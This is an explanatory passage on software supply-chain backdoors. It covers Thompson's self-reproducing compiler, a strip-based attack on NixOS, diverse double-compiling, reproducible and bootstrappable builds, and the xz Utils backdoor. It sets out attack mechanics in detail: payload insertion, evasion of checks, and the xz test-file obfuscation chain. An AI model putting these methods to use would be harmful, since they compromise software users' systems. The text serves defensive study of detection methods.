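Thompson said at a conference in March 2023 that he still had his code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, then asked him for it and published it with a commentary in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023). Cox also ran the code on a simulated 1970s Unix system.

The malicious code is 99 lines long, and a 20-line script prepares the stored text for the self-printing trick. The code examines each line of source as the compiler reads it. When it reaches the line in which the login program encrypts the user's typed password, it adds instructions that also accept the password "codenih". It identifies the compiler's source by three lines in a particular order and adds its own text at the end. The compiler then translates these additions, which exist in its memory but in no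 file on the disk. C programmers could have exposed them by asking the compiler to print the text in memory instead of compiling it, so Thompson made his code do nothing when they used that option.

Cox built the compiler in three ways.

| Compiler used | Source compiled | Resulting compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes, clean |
| Clean | Altered | 12,918 bytes, altered |
| Altered | Clean | 12,918 bytes, altered |

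The two altered binaries differed in only six bytes, which held the name of the source file. After one more rebuild, the output was identical to the compiler that produced it. Cox then installed the altered compiler, rebuilt both it and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the administrator with the password "codenih".

Ritchie wrote of the "considerable labor" of producing a working example, and Cox had imagined something that manipulated the inner workings of the compiler. Cox found that the code simply substituted text, and he was astonished by how short it was. He then wrote a similar change for the current Go compiler. It made a program that should print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead, and it too survived a rebuild from clean source.

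### How the compiler reached another group at Bell Labs

Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975. Around then, Thompson let the Programmer's Workbench group have the altered compiler to see whether they would notice. The group developed Unix tools for programmers elsewhere in the company. Thompson said in 2023, "I got somebody to steal it from me, in a very controlled sense".

The group had a good technical reason to accept a binary. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018), Mashey, a member of the group, recalled that Ritchie was always adding features to C and then rewriting the compiler to use them. An old compiler could not compile the new compiler's source, so anyone who wanted the latest version had to take the binary too. A group that refused binaries would have had to stay with an old version of the language or work out for itself how to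 get from one version to the next.

The people involved give different accounts of what happened next. Cox concludes from several of these accounts that the group became suspicious because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. Thompson told him that a bug added an extra zero byte to a stored piece of text at every rebuild. Unix at the time rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes, so Cox reckons the file would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild. The copy that Thompson kept does not have the bug.

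Mashey remembered a different clue. He thought his office mate had noticed a function name in the compiler binary and could not find it anywhere in the source. Mashey then logged in to Thompson's computer and found the malicious code. The earliest account is Ritchie's, in a 1982 message reposted in *Trojan horses* (Rees, 1985). He wrote that the backdoor lasted several months on another system at Bell Labs, until someone copied a clean binary from elsewhere. Thompson said in 2023 that the group had broken the backdoor without finding out what it was.

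These accounts are partly compatible, since a growing file could have led someone to look inside the binary, and a clean copy would have fixed the problem whether or not anyone understood it. But they conflict over how much the group understood, and most date from decades after the event. In all of them, the first clue came from the file, which was too large or contained a name that the source did not, rather than from reading the compiler's source.

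The altered compiler probably spread no further. Ritchie promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained it, though he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the National Security Agency was just acquiring the system. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (2025) reproduces a 2011 email in which Thompson also denied distributing it. According to a persistent rumour, an altered login program reached the engineering company BBN, where someone used it to log in as "kt". Cox rejects this partly because the backdoor only accepts an extra password for existing accounts.

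### From the compiler to an ordinary build tool

Thompson's code worked only if it found exact lines of text in the compiler's source. If Ritchie had rewritten one of those lines for an unrelated reason, the next compiler would not have contained the malicious code, and nobody would have known it had ever been there. The code would not have worked on the previous edition of Unix, because the compiler's source file began differently there.

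In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation by targeting `strip` instead of the compiler. `strip` is a small tool that deletes information a finished binary does not need to run, such as the names that help programmers trace faults. Thompson had remarked in his lecture that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs. Malka and colleagues tested the attack in NixOS, a version of Linux that by default runs `strip` on each program it builds.

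Like any such system, NixOS needs some working programs before it can build the rest, so it starts from a bootstrap seed of roughly twenty ready-made programs, including a compiler and a copy of `strip`. The researchers assumed that an attacker could replace one program in the seed but could not change any source code or build instructions. They replaced `strip` with an altered version. When NixOS compiled a new `strip` from clean source, the altered one processed the result, as it does with every new binary, and added the payload. The new copy did the same to its successor, and the last copy in the chain added the payload to the software that users install. By then the build tools no longer referred to the seed, so a list of their dependencies would not have led an investigator back to it.

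Malka and colleagues set out three conditions that a tool must meet to carry an attack like this:

- The system has to rely on a ready-made copy of the tool before it can build the tool from source.
- An older copy of the tool has to modify each newly built copy.
- The modified copy has to do the same job in later builds.

A compiler that compiles itself meets these conditions, and so does `strip`. The researchers checked nearly forty tools used in NixOS's standard build steps and found only one besides `strip` that clearly qualifies, `patchelf`, which changes where a binary looks for its libraries. The tools that copy finished programs into place might also qualify, depending on how each package installs itself. Most of the others do not, because they only run commands, edit text or unpack archives, and don't need to change a finished binary.

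The team measured the attack's reach by building a complete graphical installer for NixOS with a payload that printed a short message whenever a program started. Every package built successfully, and 3,790 of the 3,791 programs in the installer that a user can run from the command line printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip `strip`. The programs that printed the message were written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go, whereas an altered C compiler directly affects only programs in the languages it compiles.

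No functional test failed either, although the tests ran a whole virtual computer, opened graphical applications and installed the system from scratch. The tests passed because the payload ran first and then passed control to the genuine program, which worked as usual. Functional tests check whether a program does its job, not whether it also does something else.

The researchers altered their own copy of the seed, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to get a malicious program into the real one. They followed the payload through a single run, from the seed to the finished installer. It should survive as long as NixOS keeps using that seed or replaces it with one made by infected tools, but a seed from an independent source would end the infection. The prototype works only on certain kinds of binary, and other Linux distributions may not use `strip` in the same way. The prototype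 is also easy to spot because the researchers labelled the payload for their own convenience. A real attacker would leave out the label and the message, and could let the payload spread only from one `strip` to the next until it reached a particular target.

Rebuilding NixOS from the same seed would reproduce the payload exactly, and using a second compiler would not expose it if the same `strip` processed both outputs. A check on one build tool can therefore miss a backdoor in another.

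### How much of Thompson's moral holds

Thompson ended his lecture with the moral that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He proved only the claim that followed, that no amount of scrutiny of source code would protect anyone from untrusted code.

Cox's experiment produced two compiler binaries, one clean and one altered, from the same clean source. A reviewer who sees only the source has to give the same verdict on both, and so must be wrong about one of them. More reviewers or more skilled ones, whether people or AI models, would do no better, because the information they need isn't in the source. A more skilled reviewer would have a better chance with Åkesson's warhead program, because its mismatched types are visible in the source.

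The proof does not cover checks that use evidence from outside the source. Cox's two binaries differed in size by 2,194 bytes, about a fifth of the clean compiler's size. Someone with a trustworthy binary to compare would see the difference at once, and a specialist could find the extra instructions by disassembling the altered binary. Diverse double-compiling, which tests a compiler using a second, independent one, also uses outside evidence.

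An attacker can try to defeat these checks too. The altered compiler could add a payload to the program that lists file sizes, so that it reported 10,724 bytes, and another to the tools that display a binary's contents. Thompson took a similar precaution when he made his code inactive under the printing option. But each precaution requires more malicious code, which has to find its target in more programs, any of which may change. Investigators can also copy the suspect binary to a computer that the attacker has never touched. Even a small mistake could expose the attack, and a bug that added a single byte may have been enough to give Thompson's version away.

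Thompson predicted that such backdoors would be harder to detect at lower levels of the machine. He wrote that a well-installed one in microcode, the built-in instructions that control a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". He did not demonstrate either claim, though both may be true.

Thompson's moral is impossible to follow as advice. A programmer who writes their own login program and C compiler still needs somebody else's compiler to build them the first time. To avoid that, they would have to write the first compiler directly in machine instructions, enter it without anyone else's editor or operating system, and run it on a processor they had designed and made. Thompson himself worked on computers that another company had designed and made. Writing everything oneself would not be enough either, because people make mistakes in their own code. Microsoft's programmers wrote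 their own instruction to wipe passwords from memory, and a compiler that contained no malicious code removed it.

The lecture's subtitle is more moderate and suggests that it is perhaps more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Mashey and his colleagues trusted Thompson and Ritchie, whom they knew well, and the altered compiler reached them through that close working relationship. Knowing the author is useful evidence about a program, but like source review it can fail, so it is safer to combine it with a check that doesn't depend on the author's honesty.

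Cox observes that almost nobody checks whether the binaries of open-source systems match their source, and that programmers routinely download and run strangers' code that almost no one has examined. Most attackers therefore do not need anything as elaborate as Thompson's compiler.

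## Checking that a program was really built from its published source

Comparing a suspect compiler binary with a clean copy could expose Thompson's backdoor, but usually nobody has a copy they know to be clean. In a short 1998 posting, Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to make one. Wheeler turned the suggestion into a test called diverse double-compiling, which he first published in 2005 and later supported with a formal proof. Open-source developers have also adopted reproducible builds, which let outsiders check ordinary programs, and bootstrappable builds, which reduce the amount of ready-made binary code that everyone has to accept without checking.

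### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's notation uses c for a compiler binary and s for source code.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The suspect compiler binary |
| sA | The source code that supposedly produced it |
| cP | The "parent", the compiler that supposedly turned sA into cA |
| sP | The parent's source code, often an older version of sA |
| cT | A trusted compiler from somewhere else |

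The expression c(sP, cT) means the binary that results from compiling sP with cT. The test has three steps:

```
stage1 = c(sP, cT)       compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler
stage2 = c(sA, stage1)   compile the suspect's source with the result
stage2 = cA ?            compare the two, bit for bit
```

The test doesn't require two different compilers to produce the same binary from the same source, which they almost never do. Suppose a C program prints the result of 2 + 2. Two correct compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another binary. The parent cP and stage1 are probably very different binaries, because different compilers produced them. But both came from sP, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output when they compile sA. The parent's output was cA and stage1's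 output is stage2, so cA and stage2 should be identical.

Many compilers, including Thompson's, compile themselves, in which case sP and sA are the same. An investigator in 1975 might have had the altered compiler of 12,918 bytes, its clean source, and a C compiler written by someone else. The other compiler might produce a stage1 of 15,000 bytes, but the size of stage1 would not matter. Stage1 would behave as the clean source specifies, so it would produce a stage2 of 10,724 bytes, the size of the clean compiler. The suspect binary is larger than stage2, so it would fail the test.

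Recompiling the suspect compiler with itself would not have exposed the alteration, because the altered compiler reproduces itself exactly. Wheeler still recommends doing this first, as a control. If the compiler can't reproduce itself by the method its makers say they used, the investigator doesn't know enough about that method, and a later mismatch would be little evidence of tampering.

### What the proof assumes

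Wheeler uses "trusted" to mean only that the tester has good reason to believe cT has no triggers or payloads that would affect this particular test. The compiler cT can be slow and buggy, and can even contain backdoors aimed at other programs, as long as it compiles sP correctly. A defender could write a small compiler for this one job and never release it. An old compiler is also a good choice if the copy is genuine, because its developers are unlikely to have planted a trigger for a program that did not yet exist.

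A compiler like this may be too limited for everyday use. Relying on it for everything would also recreate the original problem, since an attacker would again need to corrupt only one compiler. If defenders use it only as a check, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers so that they produce identical results.

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic, used a theorem-proving program to find the proofs, and had a separate program check every step. The main proof runs as follows:

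1. cT translates sP accurately, so stage1 does exactly what sP specifies.
2. sP specifies a compiler that translates sA accurately, so stage2 does exactly what sA specifies.
3. If stage2 and cA are identical, cA also does exactly what sA specifies.

The first two steps each begin with an assumption. The tester also needs genuine copies of the files, a computer that doesn't interfere, and a comparison program that reports the result correctly.

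A second proof, which needs more assumptions, shows that an honest compiler will pass. The suspect must have come from compiling sA with cP, and cP must match sP. The compiler that sP describes must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. sP also must not depend on language features that different compilers may interpret differently.

If the test fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result doesn't indicate which. The cause could be a backdoor or something harmless, such as a date. A binary that does exactly what its source specifies can still fail, for instance if someone has added unused bytes to the end. A mismatch is therefore only a reason to investigate, although a match is strong evidence that the binary and source correspond.

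### Wheeler's demonstrations

Wheeler first tried the test on tcc, a small C compiler, with the GNU compiler GCC as cT. The binaries didn't match. After much work he found two harmless causes. A bug made tcc write some instructions in a longer form than necessary. tcc also stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes, which kept leftover data. After he worked around both faults, the binaries were identical.

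The second demonstration used a real attack. The researcher Goerigk had written two Lisp compilers, one correct and one that inserted malicious code into a login program and into new copies of itself. Both compiled an ordinary program correctly and reproduced themselves from the clean source. The test produced a binary identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one, and the differences included instructions that looked for the login program. Wheeler knew beforehand which compiler was corrupted, but this could hardly have influenced a bit-for-bit comparison.

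Wheeler chose GCC as his industrial-size compiler and used Intel's commercial compiler as cT. He wanted to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a popular version of Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it built that binary for anyone to recreate it. So he built his own from the source of GCC 3.0.4, after Intel's compiler had rejected three newer versions. The comparison failed again at first. GCC's build instructions were supposed to recompile everything at each stage, but they skipped one library, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two different compilers. The binaries matched after Wheeler corrected the instructions.

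The GCC demonstration shows that the method works on a large compiler if someone is patient enough. It does not show whether the GCC binaries people were using in 2009 were clean.

The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler for building other software from scratch, later applied the test to their own binary. They compiled Mes on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and afterwards with tcc, and got the same binary each time. Wheeler welcomes this in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, a web page about his work, but considers the added confidence limited. The three versions of GCC share much of their code, and the three Linux systems share important components.

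### A match does not make the source harmless

Diverse double-compiling lets reviewers read a compiler's source instead of its binary, which is far easier, but they still have to read it. If someone hid a flaw like Åkesson's mismatched types in a compiler's source, the flaw would appear in both cA and stage2, and the test would pass. The test can also pass when a compiler has features that users dislike. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to the programs it compiled, to collect data about their use. Wheeler notes that his test would not normally detect this.

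Reviewers have to read the parent's source as well. Suppose an attacker adds self-reproducing malicious code to version 2 of a compiler's source and removes it from version 3. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. The version 2 binary infects the version 3 binary, and anyone who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 will find nothing wrong. If the tester uses version 2's source as sP, stage1 will contain the malicious code and pass it to stage2, which will match the infected binary. The proof is still valid, but its second assumption is false, since version 2's source does not specify a compiler that translates version 3 accurately.

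### Do independent programmers make the same mistakes?

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that seems to undermine any check of one program against another. Engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson ran independently written programs on a million test inputs and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than would be expected by chance. Programmers probably make mistakes on the same hard parts of a specification, so two compilers might produce matching output because both are wrong in the same way.

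Wheeler replies that diverse double-compiling is meant to catch planted code, not ordinary mistakes. A compiler that recognises its own source and inserts a copy of its malicious code takes clever and deliberate programming, and two teams will not both write one by accident. The compilers also only have to handle sP and sA, whereas Knight and Leveson's programs had to agree on a million inputs. Wheeler concedes that the experiment applies if both compilers happen to mistranslate this source in the same way, an error the test would miss. He expects that to be rare in mature compilers, which usually compile themselves as part of their routine testing.

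This is a good answer to the worry about coincidence, but a common origin is more dangerous. If an ancestor of cA compiled the first version of cT, that ancestor could have infected both. Wheeler therefore recommends a trusted compiler that was never compiled with any version of the suspect, even at the start of its development. Cox writes on research!rsc that matching results mean the two compilers are either both clean or both backdoored in the same way. The second possibility is less likely the more separate their histories are.

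### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling works only if the compiler gives the same output every time. If a program's whole build has this property, outsiders can check the developers' binary by rebuilding the program from its source and comparing the two binaries. *Lila* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring such builds, defines them as reliably producing identical binaries from given source code in a defined software environment, on different machines and over time.

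Rebuilding can expose an attack on one developer's computer. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools. The counterfeit added malicious code to the apps they built, more than 4,000 of them according to one security company. The developers' own source was clean, so anyone who rebuilt one of the apps from it with the genuine Xcode would have got a different binary. If the build was otherwise reproducible, the malicious code would have been the only difference.

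For a long time, software companies had little reason to care about reproducible builds, and many Debian Linux developers thought they were not feasible. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025) write in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* that concerns about money and privacy changed these attitudes. The makers of Bitcoin's main program made it reproducible in 2011 so that nobody could slip in code to steal users' coins. The Tor Browser, which hides its users' identity, followed in 2013. Debian's developers began organised work on reproducible builds the same year.

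Building the same source twice can produce different programs, because builds pick up a lot of irrelevant information. The name of the source file alone was enough to make Thompson's two altered compilers differ. Drexel and colleagues list the most common causes of such differences among 422 known problems in Debian.

| Cause | Share of known problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | 30% | A compressed file records when someone made it |
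| Randomness | 17% | Files go into an archive in a different order each time |
| Paths | 16% | The compiler records the folder it was working in |

Most differences between builds of the same source are easy to fix one at a time. Many tools now accept a fixed date from whoever runs the build, and GCC has an option to leave out the full path. But there are thousands of programs, and any new version can bring a problem back.

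Looking for harmless differences also turns up real errors. Drexel and colleagues set up a computer to rebuild the packages of Arch Linux, another version of Linux, and traced 16 of the mismatches to a single fault. All 16 packages were related to Certbot, which millions of people use to obtain certificates for encrypted websites. A script had changed the version number partway through the build, so the official packages used a different version of a component from the one in the published instructions. The error was accidental, and nobody had noticed it.

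By November 2023, 95.2% of the packages in Debian's current release were reproducible on ordinary PCs, as were 75.8% of Arch Linux's packages. Both projects still shipped packages that were not reproducible. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) studied an Android app store that builds apps from source, and found that the share of reproducible apps had risen over the years. But when the researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 old versions that had once been reproducible, they found that apps become harder to rebuild as the surrounding tools change. This means a binary that nobody checks at release may be impossible to check later.

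The figures are much worse for Docker, a system that packs a program together with everything it needs to run. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) found that only 2.7% of the Docker builds it tested were identical without any adjustment. The contents of 78.7% still differed after the researchers controlled the build conditions and ignored details such as file dates.

A high percentage of reproducible packages protects users only if independent people rebuild them. Drexel and colleagues found few who did, and most of the existing test computers belonged to the Reproducible Builds project. The researchers ran their own verifier on a refurbished desktop PC, so cost is not the main obstacle.

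Where an exact match is not possible, Wheeler suggests accepting builds whose differences should not affect what the program does, such as dates or a few extra files of known types. This is a useful compromise for the huge public collections of code that nobody manages closely. But it brings back human judgement, which an attacker can exploit, for example by putting a malicious program in a file that checkers normally ignore. The malicious program would do harm only if the original source ran that file, and Wheeler thinks a reviewer would find such an instruction highly suspicious.

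### A tampered tool on both sides of the comparison

The altered `strip` in the NixOS experiment would pass both kinds of check, because it acts after the compiler has finished. Write strip* for the altered version, and suppose the tester, like the original developers, uses it:

```
shipped compiler = strip*(cA)
test result      = strip*(stage2)
```

The compiler is clean, so cA and stage2 are identical, and they stay identical after the altered `strip` adds the same payload to both. As Malka and colleagues put it, the tampered tool "sits on both sides of the comparison and cancels out". Reproducible builds miss the attack for a similar reason. Anyone who starts from the same bootstrap seed will run the same altered `strip` and get the same infected binary, so ten people rebuilding the program would provide almost no more evidence than one.

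This is consistent with Wheeler's proof, which assumes that everything involved in the test is trustworthy. His remedy is to count more of the system as part of the "compiler". The tester would build `strip` from its source with unrelated tools and use that copy for the comparison. The shipped binary would then contain a payload that the test result lacked. In principle, the tester can extend this to the operating system and every other program on the computer. Each addition requires more source code, exact build records, and independent tools, and Wheeler found the test difficult even for GCC alone.

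### Shrinking the bootstrap seed

Bootstrappable builds reduce the number of binaries in which malicious code could be hidden. NixOS starts from roughly twenty finished programs, while GNU Guix, another version of Linux, has reduced its seed, the binary code it starts from, to a few hundred bytes. From that seed, Guix builds increasingly capable programs from source, including GNU Mes, until it has a modern compiler and can build everything else.

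A specialist can check a few hundred bytes by hand, instruction by instruction. Thompson's malicious code added 2,194 bytes to the compiler, several times the size of the entire Guix seed. An attacker would have to find room in the seed for code that recognised and altered programs much further along the chain, without stopping the seed from doing its own job.

A language's developers can also provide a way to build its compiler without unexplained binaries. The Go compiler is written in Go, but its developers always build it with an earlier release, so anyone can start with version 1.4, which is written in C, use it to build version 1.5, and continue to the present. According to research!rsc, this leaves no point at which a backdoor could survive only in a Go binary. The first step still requires a trusted C compiler, which diverse double-compiling or a chain like Guix's can help provide.

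Bootstrappable builds don't fully protect against attacks like Thompson's, because the chain has to run on a computer whose operating system or processor could alter its output at any step. Drexel and colleagues therefore go too far in calling them a "definitive protective measure". Some developers are working on a tiny operating system that people can build from a similarly small seed, which would leave the hardware as the remaining risk. Wheeler thinks testers could in theory apply diverse double-compiling to chips, but showing that two chips are identical is much harder than showing that two files are.

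The chain also replaces hard-to-read binaries with a large amount of source code that someone has to read. A rebuild can confirm only that a binary came from the files the rebuilder used. If a project's release archive contains a malicious file that is missing from the repository where reviewers work, a rebuild from the archive will reproduce the backdoor and match the released binary exactly.

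## The xz Utils backdoor in test files and release scripts

On 24 February 2024, a person or group using the name Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of xz Utils, a free set of compression tools that most versions of Linux rely on. The release archive contained a malicious file that was missing from the project's repository, the shared record of its source code and every change to it. On certain systems, building the package from the archive created a backdoor in the program that handles remote logins. Jia Tan was authorized to publish the release, having become one of the project's two maintainers after more than a year of mostly useful work.

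### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format in the 2000s with some help from others, and in 2021 he was still maintaining the software without pay. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next. Jia Tan's first contribution, on 29 October 2021, was a harmless settings file for text editors. The second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. More small patches followed, which Cox thinks look fine even in retrospect.

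In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Collin had not yet accepted one of Jia Tan's patches. Collin had already accepted four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone was maintaining the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

The messages then became harsher. Kumar wrote in June that there would be no progress "until there is new maintainer". Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens sympathized, added that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. By the end of the month Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

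The journalist Brian Krebs later noted that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in collections of stolen data. Cox thinks somebody probably invented these people to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, counted eight new people on the mailing list around this time, six of whom were active only then. They found no direct link between those accounts and Jia Tan, and real users of free software also send rude messages to tired volunteers.

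By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan had commit access, which let them change the repository without anyone else's approval. Over the following year they took over most of the releases and announcements. They also changed the contact address for a Google service that tests open-source programs with unusual input, so that its bug reports went to them. An overworked maintainer would gladly delegate all these jobs.

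### From a test file to the login server

The backdoor targeted sshd, the server program that lets administrators log in to a computer remotely. Sshd doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other versions of Linux had modified it to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops a computer's services. The modified sshd loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma, the compression library in xz Utils. Any code in liblzma would therefore run inside sshd.

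The payload was compiled machine code, which would have looked suspicious in the repository without a disguise. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added it, compressed and scrambled, inside files in the test data folder. A compression library needs compressed test files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them correctly. A note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that people had made many of the files by hand, byte by byte, and that there was no better source code than the files themselves. A reviewer could see that Jia Tan had added test files but could not read their contents.

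The script that activated the payload existed only in the release archive. xz uses Autotools, a widely used set of programs that generates long configuration scripts so software will build on many kinds of computer. Maintainers usually put the generated scripts in the archive for users' convenience and leave them out of the repository. Jia Tan included an altered copy of a standard Autotools file called `build-to-host.m4`. In *The xz attack shell script* (2024), Cox goes through the alterations line by line and finds them fairly plausible at first sight. The copyright date was current, the version number had gone up, and the new lines were no more obscure than those around them.

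During a build, the altered file searched the source folder for a file containing a particular pattern of hash signs. It found one, a supposedly corrupt test file, and assembled a command that did the following:

```
read the "corrupt" test file
swap tabs with spaces, and dashes with underscores
decompress the result
run it as a script
```

Swapping the characters repaired the corruption. The resulting script decompressed a second test file, discarded 1,024 bytes, kept the next 2,048, and repeated this through the file. Further unscrambling turned the kept bytes into a third script, which installed the payload.

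The third script continued only if it was running on an ordinary 64-bit Linux PC with a particular compiler and linker, as part of a build of a Debian package or an RPM package, the format used by Fedora and Red Hat. Someone who downloaded the archive and compiled it by hand would have got a clean library. Andres Freund, the developer who exposed the backdoor after noticing slow logins, thought the package-build condition was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). If every check succeeded, the script added a few lines in different parts of the build instructions, and the build then linked the payload into liblzma.

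The payload still had to take control of sshd. In June 2023, a contributor called Hans Jansen had submitted a change that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a checksum routine for the computer's processor. The library makes this choice while a program is starting, before Linux locks the program's table of function addresses to protect it from attackers. The payload ran during this choice and redirected the table's entry for `RSA_public_decrypt`, a function that sshd calls to check a user's key.

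From then on, the attacker's code ran at every login that used such a key. It appears to have passed ordinary users on to the normal check. The trigger was a certificate that only the holder of the attacker's secret key could make, and that person could use it to run any command on the computer without logging in. No ordinary test would have presented such a certificate, and nobody else who found the backdoor could have used it.

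Each visible piece had an innocent explanation.

| What a reviewer could see | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A new way to choose a checksum routine, June 2023 | It makes the library slightly faster |
| A request to switch this feature off in Google's tests, July 2023 | It conflicts with one of the testing tools |
| Unreadable test files, 23 February 2024 | Compression libraries need them |
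| A file in the archive but not in the repository, 24 February | Archives normally contain generated files |
| Replacements for two test files, 9 March | Random data went into the originals, so nobody could recreate them |

Some of these explanations may be true. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether Jansen's change was an honest improvement that Jia Tan exploited. Cox is more suspicious, because Jansen returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version and has no other presence on the internet.

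### The weeks after the release

In late February, Jia Tan also disabled a safety feature by adding a single full stop. The xz command can use Landlock, a Linux sandboxing feature that lets a program give up most of its permissions before it opens an untrusted file. Not every system has Landlock, so the build instructions test for it by compiling a short C program that uses it, and they leave the feature out if the compiler reports an error. The stray full stop was in this test program, so it could never compile and the build left Landlock out on every system.

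Collin committed this change, according to the project's records, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the full stop. In almost any other file, the compiler would have stopped at such an error and reported it, but here the build instructions treated every error as a sign that the feature was missing. The developers of Autoconf, one of the Autotools programs, have since been adding syntax checks for short test programs like this one. Landlock protects the xz command and not the library, so the login backdoor did not need the change. Cox therefore suspects Jia Tan was preparing something else.

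In early March, Red Hat's systems began to report memory errors in liblzma that the backdoor had caused. Jia Tan published a false fix on 8 March, quietly replaced the two test files with corrected ones the next day, and released version 5.6.1. A developer had proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma, which would have stopped the backdoor from reaching sshd, and systemd's maintainers accepted the proposal on 5 March. Jia Tan therefore had to get the new xz into the next releases of Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu before they adopted the new systemd, and lobbied all three. When Freund warned of the backdoor on 29 March, it had reached mainly test releases. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

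### What a careful reviewer could have caught

Otto Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, later audited the package and concluded in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (2025) that a diligent colleague could not reasonably have noticed the backdoor when importing the new version. He did find two small clues. The first was that Jia Tan had added test files without adding any test that used them. Programmers often commit data and code separately, with little explanation, so Kekäläinen thinks only another xz developer, which in practice meant Collin, would have known that this was unusual for the project. The second was that the altered Autotools file had version number 30, while copies in other Debian packages were numbered 3, 5a or 5b.

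Kekäläinen also criticises Debian's practices. He knows of no system that verifies whether the source archives in Debian came from the projects they are attributed to. About 7% of Debian's packages are not on its shared code-hosting site, and some important ones have no recorded history of changes. Developers prepare packages in so many different ways that a reviewer can't easily tell a harmless oddity from a malicious one. He wants Debian to agree on a common procedure and to have colleagues review each other's packages.

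On the day of Freund's warning, another packager, Antonio Russo, proposed that Debian automatically compare every release archive with its repository. Guillem Jover, who works on Debian's package manager, replied in *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024) that legitimate generated files would produce too many differences for malicious ones to stand out. Kekäläinen's listing for a later, clean release of xz supports him. The four largest generated files added over 63,000 lines to the archive, while `build-to-host.m4` had 274. Debian's build process regenerates Autotools files, but it didn't replace the altered `build-to-host.m4` with a genuine copy, because that file shared its name with one from a code collection that xz didn't use.

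Comparing the altered `build-to-host.m4` directly with the genuine version would have worked better. They differed by only a few dozen lines, some of which searched the test folder and ran what they found there. Kekäläinen considers it unreasonable to ask people to check every such file against its standard version. A program with a library of standard versions could do it in seconds, so people would only have to read the differences, although it would also flag files that projects had changed for good reasons.

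In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025), Julien Malka suggested a way to check a release archive without reading its files. The extra files in a legitimate archive should not affect the finished library, so he built xz once from the release archive and once from GitHub's automatic snapshot of the repository, and compared the results. With a clean version of xz, the two libraries were identical.

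The two libraries also matched when Malka built the backdoored version, because the malicious script did nothing in NixOS. He got a mismatch only after he set the variable that marks an RPM build. The library from the archive was then 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained an extra function. He knew which variable to set because others had already analyzed the backdoor, and he admits that his title is "a little bit catchy".

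The experiment does show that such a check belongs in a distribution's normal packaging process. If Debian had built xz from both sources this way, the malicious script would have run in only one build, and the libraries would have differed. Nobody would have had to suspect xz beforehand. The method requires the package to be reproducible, and Malka found that xz was reproducible in all 17 past versions of the NixOS package collection that he sampled.

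Jover had already raised a stronger objection to any comparison between archive and repository. The payload was in the repository, and Jia Tan could have committed the script there too, in which case both builds would have contained the backdoor and matched. Jover wrote that a dishonest, patient maintainer can still "sneak nasty stuff even in plain sight", and he pointed to the Underhanded C Contest.

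He is right that the comparison can't detect malicious code in the repository. It would still have forced Jia Tan to put the script where Collin and others could see it, with a date and a name attached. That may not have been much of an obstacle, since reviewers comment on build files less than on any other kind. But Jia Tan had been able to commit the script for more than a year and chose not to, which suggests they thought the archive was a safer place for it.

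Making the test files unavailable to the build until the library was finished would also have stopped this attack, wherever the script was, because the script would have had nothing to extract. An attacker who expected this could use other files that people can't read, such as the compiled translations that xz also ships, so a project would have to keep its build from accessing any binary file it didn't strictly need.

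### An attacker or a keen volunteer

People could also try to recognise a dishonest contributor before the malicious code arrives. Przymus and Durieux studied this possibility using 1,020 commits, 307 mailing list messages and nearly 3,000 recorded actions on GitHub. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, which take little expertise and attract little scrutiny. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

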